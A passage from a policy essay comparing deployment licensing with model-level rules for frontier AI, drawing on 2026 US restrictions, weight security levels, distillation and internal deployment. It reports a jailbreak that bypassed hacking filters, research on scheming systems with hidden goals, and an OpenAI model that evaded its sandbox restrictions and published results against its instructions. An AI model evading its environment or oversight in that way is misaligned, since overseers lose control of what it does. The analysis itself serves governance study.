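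A model trained on filtered data may know little about dangerous viruses, but it can still write phishing emails, find flaws in software and give bad legal advice. It remains a general-purpose model, so a regulator would still need to know who was using it and for what. In McDermid and colleagues' terms for safety cases, the developer could make an inability argument about biological weapons but would need control arguments for everything else.

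Filtering out those other abilities would make the model lose more of its usefulness. As with refusals, the loss is small only for knowledge that few people need, such as parts of virology. Finding software flaws to fix them takes the same skill as finding them to exploit, so removing that skill would remove much of what customers pay for.

If a regulator made any of these changes a condition of the hospital's license, it would be regulating the model through the license. A developer will not retrain its main model for just one hospital, so it would either change the model for every customer or decline the hospital's business. A specialist model avoids that choice because the developer can build it separately and leave the large model unchanged. But the large model would remain on the developer's own computers with all its abilities.

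## How the United States restricted access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI began offering their strongest models to different customers on different terms, and the federal government intervened to decide who could use several of them. These decisions are the closest thing to a trial of deployment licensing, though not intended as one, because each involved choosing whether to restrict a whole model, one version of it, a group of customers or a particular use.

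| Date in 2026 | Event | Who decided | What the decision restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview goes to selected organizations | Anthropic | Customers |
| June 9 | Fable 5 goes on general sale; Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners | Anthropic | Hacking and some other uses, outside the vetted group |
| June 12 | Both models go offline | Commerce Department, then Anthropic | Both versions, for every use |
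| June 26 | Mythos 5 returns to some American organizations | The government | Customers |
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 partners | OpenAI, at the government's request | Customers |
| June 30 | The government lifts its controls; Fable 5 returns the next day | Commerce Department | Hacking uses, through a stricter filter |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 goes on general release | OpenAI, after government approval | Prohibited uses, through safeguards |
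| September | GPT-6 Astra goes on general release without its full hacking functions | OpenAI | Uses |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 goes on general sale; Mythos 5.2 is open to applicants | Anthropic | Uses, with exceptions for vetted customers |

### Selected customers for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but offered it only to customers it chose. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model's skill at security work comes directly from its broader ability to understand and change complex software. Anthropic therefore had no separate hacking feature to leave out, so it could either restrict who used the model or build safeguards strong enough for general release.

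At launch, eleven outside organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, joined to use the model for defensive security work. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries, according to the notices collected in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the company's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare.

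Limiting the model to chosen customers also kept it from people with harmless uses for it. A hospital that wanted it to write discharge summaries, for example, could not buy it.

The announcement revived the question of whether governments should license such models. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball rejected a licensing body modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He thought the risks of a general-purpose technology were too varied for one agency to handle, and that a license would concentrate too much power and invite political pressure. He wanted national transparency rules, government tests for national-security risks and private inspectors to check developers' claims. His objection about varied risks is weaker against deployment licenses, since a health regulator could judge the hospital's application while another regulator handled banks.

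### The June executive order

President Trump was expected to sign an order on advanced AI in May but delayed it over concerns about regulation, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). On June 2 he signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, with the help of a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The draft that Trump had turned down in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's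 *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

The framework sorts models by capability and then releases them to customers in stages. It takes almost no account of declared uses. A partial exception is that the order told agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain security tools and, where appropriate, covered models. A rural hospital might therefore get access to a powerful model for checking its network before it could use the same model to draft a discharge summary.

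Trump explicitly said that these provisions did not authorize a mandatory license. Just Security pointed out that he could not lawfully have created one by order without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to its existing powers over exports.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, share the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters to detect dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic deliberately set these filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so its staff could investigate jailbreaks.

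This arrangement restricted ordinary customers less than the one in April. The hospital could have used Fable 5 for its summaries from the first day, because the restriction now covered only a set of dangerous subjects. But customers did not have to declare what they were using Fable for, so neither Anthropic nor the government had a list of users and their tasks.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and reported it that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It continued to sell its other models.

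The government had formally restricted only one class of customer, but in practice this stopped access to the model, because a company can enforce a restriction only if it can tell which customers it covers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that companies now needed to consider controls for checking nationality. A hospital already has employment records and named accounts, so it could in principle have kept the system running for its American doctors.

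The government's letter did not explain its security concern in any detail, and the two sides have since given different accounts of it. Anthropic traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that many weaker models it tested could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

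The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the export controls. It said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable 5 users the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

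Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic also says that testers at CAISI, the federal testing body, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong both before and after the suspension. This supports Anthropic's account somewhat, but it is Anthropic's own report of what the testers thought.

The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the directive. According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, an official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. The treatment of Mythos 5 suggests another motive too. Its vetted users already had permission to do much of what Fable's filters blocked, so a way around those filters was no reason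 to cut them off. Concern about the model's abilities, or about foreigners having access to them, would explain the directive better.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Mythos 5 returned first, on June 26, when the government let Anthropic restore it for a set of American organizations. It had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but officials probably found it easier to approve a short list of known customers than the whole public. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

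Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, and those requests then went to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the controls as a license requirement. The commitments Anthropic published include giving government testers early access to its models and safeguards, promptly reporting serious jailbreaks, and providing computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could not have learned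 from any of this what requirements their own models would have to meet.

Anthropic's proposed remedy was a common scale for jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack;
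- how easily other people could find it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first point. It might score higher on the third and fourth, because the technique, as the company itself described it, amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which anyone might think of. The overall grade would depend on how the scale weighs the four points, and Anthropic called its proposal a work in progress.

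### The restriction on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners instead (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20 partners.

How much control the government had is a little unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part, which could mean it only gave notice. But according to Park's *The Federal Gate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer". If Altman's description was accurate, officials were in effect licensing customers.

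The preview covered the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. The restriction applied even to Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, a model customers could already use. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why the restriction included the cheaper models.

OpenAI accepted the request as a short-term step but objected to making it the long-term default, because it would keep the best tools from everyone, including defenders. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public the next day.

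The GPT-5.6 restriction was much less disruptive than the suspension of Fable 5 because it came before many people relied on GPT-5.6. Fable's customers lost a working service on a Friday evening. If the hospital had been using Fable, its doctors would have gone back to writing every summary themselves. The hospital could not simply have switched to another model, because the license sketched earlier names one version.

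### Licensing without published criteria

Several observers concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models, regardless of what the executive order called the arrangement. Transformer wrote that some form of government permission was probably necessary for truly dangerous models, but called the administration's approach the worst version of it. The administration had acted after release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds, under export laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

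The lack of criteria made the government's motives hard to judge. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk", so Transformer could not tell whether the administration feared the model or wanted to hurt the company. An editorial in *The Economist*, reprinted by Mint, said the later restriction on OpenAI had eased fears that the government was acting on a grudge. It should ease them only partly, because the government ordered Anthropic to comply but only asked OpenAI. But if Anthropic had already refused a request, as the official told Axios, that alone might explain the harsher treatment.

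Dean Ball, who had opposed a licensing body in April, wrote about the subject again on the day of OpenAI's preview. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer that its views are not OpenAI's, he agreed that the risks were real and that the government had to act. But he complained that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He predicted that the officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard.

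That prediction proved wrong within two weeks, when the government cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without publishing a standard. His complaint has held up better. In August, an official said the voluntary framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. Conner had earlier warned, in an article for the Center for American Progress, that under secret rules a president could name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's. He acknowledged that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He wanted Congress to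 allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

Ball also argued for wide access. Developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release, he wrote, and they need large numbers of real users to find out which safeguards are too strict or too weak. He added that people discover what a general-purpose technology is for by using it. This last point is a serious objection to declared deployments. For example, a nurse who found that the hospital's drafting system was good at explaining medicines to patients in plain language would have discovered a valuable use by breaking the license. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring licenses only for high-stakes uses, but the problem would remain in hospitals, where most new uses affect patients.

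The editorial in Mint argues that permanently blocking access would not work, because China's best models are only months behind and mostly open-weight. It also warns against holding back several generations of models, since people adapt better to steady improvement than to one sudden jump. It favors evaluating models for a period, then releasing them in stages to trusted institutions. Elected leaders would decide how much risk to accept and leave the testing to technical bodies, perhaps run by industry under government oversight.

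Unlike deployment licensing, which limits what people do with a model, staged release limits who has it at first. Staging is a sensible protection against hacking, because defenders can use the head start to repair software before attackers get the model. It does much less for a hospital that uses the model, because a wrong dose is as dangerous a year after release as in the first week.

### Restricting functions for most users

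By September, the companies were again relying mainly on limits on use. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. It began releasing the model two days later, starting with a limited set of organizations and planning to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking functions, though OpenAI planned to extend looser safeguards to more customers through its Daybreak program. OpenAI let many more people use Astra than the GPT-5.6 preview, but restricted its hacking functions.

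Anthropic kept separate public and restricted versions when it updated both in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organizations must apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs for security and the life sciences. Fable's filters block exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An older model answers those requests instead. The same request may therefore be allowed for one model and forbidden for another, roughly as it would be under a license that named both a model and a task.

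Claude Security comes even closer to a deployment license. The product scans a company's code for flaws, monitors the code as it changes and tracks repairs. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it even if they have not joined the verification program for security. Presumably Anthropic worries less about who the customer is because the product limits the model to a set task. However, Anthropic set these terms itself, without a regulator's approval.

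### Bills that would set a standard

Congress had not enacted any of this by late November. In *United States*, Tam describes federal policy as still largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills pending.

The American AI Security Act, which two members of the House introduced on November 10, would require review before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and their plans for deploying it. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but they could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. They would also need a new review after substantially modifying a model. The bill would therefore license the release of a model, though the NSA could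 take the planned deployments into account.

Anthropic has privately circulated a draft bill that sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. In June, Anthropic had still listed several ways the government might block a release.

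Either bill would probably have changed what happened to Fable 5. Under the House bill, government testers might have found the bypass before any customer depended on the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have had to show a judge that the Amazon technique threatened enormous harm, which would have been difficult if Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was subject to the June directive, so its preference for that test is unsurprising.

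### Why a failed filter stopped the whole model

Anthropic had divided one model into two versions by use and customer. In June, the government stopped both versions for everyone after somebody got around a filter on the public one. This doesn't show that a bypassed filter must lead to a general shutdown, though someone who favors model-level rules could cite it as evidence that limits on use do not last. The administration was already in a dispute with the company, had no agreed scale for deciding how serious the bypass was, and chose a legal tool that controls foreigners' access to a technology. A statute written for the purpose could have let officials order Anthropic to block one kind of request until it had a better filter.

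The government also had no record of declared deployments. With such a record, it could have checked which deployments exposed the weakness. Nobody could have used the hospital's system to search a codebase for flaws, because it accepts only patient records and produces only summaries. A regulator could have suspended the public chat service without suspending the hospital's system.

A worse jailbreak would be harder to handle this way. If thousands of licensed deployments relied on the same filter, a regulator could not review them one at a time while attackers were exploiting the jailbreak. It would need the power to suspend them all, which for a general assistant open to the public would amount to stopping the model.

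The way the suspension ended is better evidence for licensing uses. The only technical fix Anthropic describes is a new filter around Fable 5, with no change to the underlying model. The government had suspended the model, but it accepted the filter, together with promises about future testing, as enough to let sales resume.

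## Stolen, copied and openly released weights

The filter that put Fable 5 back on sale runs on Anthropic's computers, so it has no effect on a copy of the weights running elsewhere. Deployment licenses have the same weakness, because a regulator can inspect or fine a hospital that holds a license but not an unknown thief running a stolen copy.

A thief who copied the weights behind the hospital's drafting system would get the whole general model without the filter, accounts or log, and could connect it to any tools. The copied model would still have its refusal training, but further training can remove that, so only a limit that resists retraining, such as filtered training data, might still hold.

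Running a stolen copy of a model costs little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organization RAND (2024), puts the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price a thief could generate a million words for under $7, whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

A developer can also lose control of a model's abilities without a theft. It may publish the weights itself, or a rival may train its own model on the original's answers, a practice known as distillation. The rival never obtains the weights, but its model gains some of the original's abilities. Better security can prevent theft, but it is irrelevant to open release and does little about distillation, which works through ordinary customer access.

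### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then sorted attackers into five classes and described the level of security that would probably stop each one. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
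|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
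| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because the files are so large. Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If hardware limited outgoing traffic to ten million bits per second, the copy would take more than 18 days, and the security team would have a fair chance of noticing. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful. Others thought they would fail and would interfere with legitimate work.

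The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some believed SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

### How well developers guard weights in 2026

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stronger protections under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). According to a blog post on the company's latest risk report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the protections cover attacks by criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently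 stop those attackers.

The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. It withheld its caveats on six of them from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses.

Outside assessments agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the security of companies' internal models, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. AI Lab Watch, which critiques companies' safety plans, objects that Google DeepMind presents its planned security measures only as recommendations, with no mechanism to hold the company to them. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry, one level above that estimate for frontier companies.

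Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft of what SL5 would require, with advice from security staff at several AI companies. They want companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Today's AI chips fall short of the draft standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep memory private, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

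### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of weights from its own servers. The nearest known cases are leaks. RAND wrote in 2024 that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Intruders have since come fairly close to stealing weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned private details of its technology. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning of the breach and said nobody had reached the weights. Anthropic could cut off their access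 by canceling the key, but it could not have done so if they had copied the weights.

The lack of confirmed thefts is some reassurance about criminals, since a gang that sold or published a leading model would probably give itself away. It is much less reassuring about states. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never hears of most attacks by the best-resourced states, and RAND found that most advanced intruders go unnoticed for years. A foreign intelligence service would also have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself.

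### Security duties as a reply

People who favor licensing uses over restricting models can answer that theft calls for better security, which doesn't have to limit what a model can do.

That is true, but a duty to guard the weights is still a model-level rule, and it has to start early. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection:

- training;
- research on the trained model;
- the developer's internal use;
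- service to customers over the internet;
- copies that another organization runs on its own machines.

A license for the hospital would exist only in the last two. A regulator could refuse to license any model whose developer had poor security, but by the first application the weights might already have been on the developer's servers for months. The strongest protections take even longer to put in place, because companies have to plan buildings and influence chip designs years ahead.

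A sensible law would also require more security for more dangerous models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that companies' own policies already work this way. But somebody then has to assess what a model can do before anyone declares a use for it, which is much of the work that deployment licensing was meant to avoid. Requiring the same security for every model instead would be either ruinous for small developers or too weak for the largest ones.

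At the highest level, SL5, security also starts to limit use. The network that Thiergart and colleagues describe has no outside connections, so a model confined to it could not answer requests from a hospital. RAND thought developers would need more research before serving customers at SL5. Security limits use much less at SL3, which leading companies seem to have roughly reached while selling to millions of people.

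Deployment licenses could even make model weights more tempting to steal. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's risk report, the company expects theft to become more attractive as developers check customers more closely and make distillation harder, because closing one route makes the remaining ones worth more effort. Licensing would close more routes, which is a practical reason to put security rules in place first.

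Enforcing these security rules looks feasible, at least for companies that want to stay in business. A second report from RAND studied how governments enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that successful regimes need a capable institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. The rules would not protect everything of value, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of the know-how behind a model can be passed on in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen.

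Open release is the harder problem, because security duties are sufficient only for developers that want to keep their weights private anyway. A law that required a developer to guard a dangerous model's weights against theft but allowed it to publish them would make little sense. RAND's 2024 report says that decisions about publishing should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access. A government that agreed would need a rule on release, which in the United States might face the speech-law objections to restricting weights.

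### Training a rival on a model's answers

A deployment license handles distillation better than any other kind of copying, because the copier has to use the model first. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology. A hospital that made 6,000 drafts a month would pass the transcript threshold in under two months, but a model trained on those drafts would learn mainly to write discharge summaries. Transcripts from an agent that writes and runs software would teach a rival far more, so a license for such an agent would need volume limits and monitoring for bulk collection.

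Anthropic also makes the model's answers less useful to anyone trying to copy it. Customers see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model rewrites many of the remarks that Fable 5 makes between uses of its tools. The company tested the rewriting by training other models on real transcripts. It clearly reduced how much they improved at coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic says the defense is not yet very robust against someone who tries to get around it.

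Nobody knows how much rivals gain from distillation. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, senior American officials accused Chinese developers of "stealing" through distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* replied that the share of Kimi's ability that came from American models, rather than its developers' own skill, was unknown. If the share is large, better controls on customers would noticeably slow the spread of dangerous abilities. Either way, once the developer of a distilled model publishes its weights, the original model's license does not cover it.

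### Use restrictions in the terms of open models

Some developers publish their weights but forbid certain uses in the accompanying terms. For example, the terms for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, forbid using it to predict whether a person will commit a crime. These private licenses resemble deployment licenses only in that they try to control use without changing the model.

License terms that restrict use spread quickly at first. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, counted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The most common family of licenses with such terms covered 209 entries in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when it made up 24% of entries with a license. It was less common among the most downloaded models.

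Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the same site in January 2026 for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. Only 106 (21.2%) referred to an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licenses. Alibaba, whose Qwen models made up almost a fifth of the sample, publishes a usage policy, but neither the models' documentation nor their licenses mention it.

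Chae and colleagues doubt that a developer could enforce many of these policies in court:

- Open-source licenses rest on copyright, which requires a human author, so weights may not qualify for it.
- American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to and that users never clearly accepted.
- A standard license such as Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, and may override a separate policy that takes some of them back.

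A developer that wrote its policy into the license and made users accept it before downloading would be in a stronger legal position. It would still have trouble finding out how they used the model, because it would have no logs to inspect. Chae and colleagues suggest that sharing sites could remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. They leave it to future research to determine whether any of these measures reduces misuse.

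Authorities can enforce the law against some users of open weights. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can receive a legal demand to take a model down. There is no such operator when a fraudster runs a small model on a private computer.

A deployment license could work well for a hospital that downloads an open model, because hospitals are easy to find. The hospital could run the model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building. The license would have to make the hospital responsible for all filtering and monitoring, since the developer would see none of the traffic. The license would not affect anyone else who downloaded the same weights.

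### What a four-month lead is worth

A second reply to the case for model-level rules is that they only delay the spread of a model's capabilities. Even if a developer guards its weights perfectly, somebody else will soon release the weights of a similarly capable model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

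An average like this can hide large differences between subjects, and observers disagree about particular models. The ai.rud.is post said in August that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, was already as capable as Mythos 5, which was then only two months old, but it gave no test results. Transformer judged in July that Kimi K3 still trailed the leading American models.

The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose they get a new model on its first day and need *D* months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit, while attackers get an equally good open model four months later. The public is then exposed for *D* − 4 months, or not at all if *D* is four or less, instead of the full *D* months without the delay.

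| Months defenders need | Months exposed without the delay | Months exposed with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 67% |
| 24 | 24 | 20 | 17% |

A large software company that can repair its own products in weeks might belong in the first row. Many other organizations are closer to the last. RAND's report describes criminals who broke into computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, and a breach at the password company LastPass that began with a flaw for which a fix had been available for over two years. Four months will not much help a hospital that takes two years to install an update. Biological weapons are a worse case, because no software update protects people from a virus. The delay would help there mainly if governments spent it on physical barriers such as order screening.

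If developers guard every new model, the best freely available model stays four months behind year after year. Defenders get a head start on each dangerous ability, but the ability still becomes freely available eventually.

The delay is also partly a result of policy. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to leaked remarks reported by Transformer. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer concluded that export controls on chips would do more than sanctions against companies that distill American models. Export controls may also do more to preserve the lead than an American rule on releasing weights, which would not bind a developer in China, even though they restrict neither models nor their uses.

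The argument from open models therefore supports deployment licensing less strongly than it first appears to. If a criminal can download a comparable open model after four months, licenses on the closed model stop constraining that criminal when the rules on its weights do. The licenses would still protect patients from careless use in hospitals, which is a good reason to have them but has little to do with theft. The four-month delay also depends on security, because a thief who published a leading model's weights would shorten the delay for that model to the time the theft took.

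## Use inside the company that built the model

A developer holds its model's weights from the first day of training and can run the model for its own staff without selling anything. If the law requires a license only when a customer gets access, the company can use the model for months, at any scale and with broad permissions, before it has to declare anything. If it never gives customers access, it never has to declare the model.

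Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that using a model before its release makes it harder to separate development from deployment, and the issue has drawn more attention since. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a 2026 brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

Outsiders know little about how long companies use models internally before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, gives only a few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024, using some of the time for safety research. A long wait is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith, and may be prudent.

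The internal version of a model can also differ greatly from the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions that companies use for research and that comply with any request. An internal system may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and use other AI systems, and staff with the right access can rewrite its instructions. The hospital's drafting system has none of these powers, even if both systems run on the same weights.

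### The risks Apollo Research named

Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. The first is loss of control. A company might unknowingly give its research work to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The system could then gain access to computing power and influence the training of its successors without its supervisors noticing.

The second risk is a concentration of power. If AI systems did the work of a company's researchers, the company could multiply its research staff at will and pull far ahead of everyone else, including the government, without outsiders knowing. Stix and colleagues fear that this could eventually disrupt democratic institutions.

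A license would help more against loss of control than against a company accumulating power. Loss of control depends partly on what the system can reach, and a license can list the system's permissions. But a company could accumulate power using systems that followed its instructions exactly and complied fully with their licenses. The government would at least learn from the license application that such systems existed.

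Both dangers depend on how much research AI systems do. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is not independent. Even if it is accurate, Claude's share of the work may differ from its share of the progress. But the rise within six months makes it hard to treat internal use as a minor exception to a licensing scheme.

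### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the company trained to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. After OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access, the model behaved in ways that tests before deployment had missed.

In one evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, an office messaging service. Instead, it spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment and submitted its method to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later records cite the method. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced one entry that built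 on it. The model had no customers, but it affected work at other organizations before OpenAI had told the public about the problem.

OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions over longer tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. The evidence comes from OpenAI alone, and a replayed task does not always go the same way.

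A license for customer deployments would not have covered OpenAI's internal use of the model. If internal use had required a license, OpenAI would have supported its application with the tests that missed the problem, so approval in advance would have done little good. The useful terms would have been monitoring and the power to suspend, but OpenAI monitored the model and paused the work without a regulator. A license would mainly have added an outsider who heard about the pause at the time and had a say in when work resumed.

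### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI published that account on July 20, the same day its security team connected some suspicious activity to an intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

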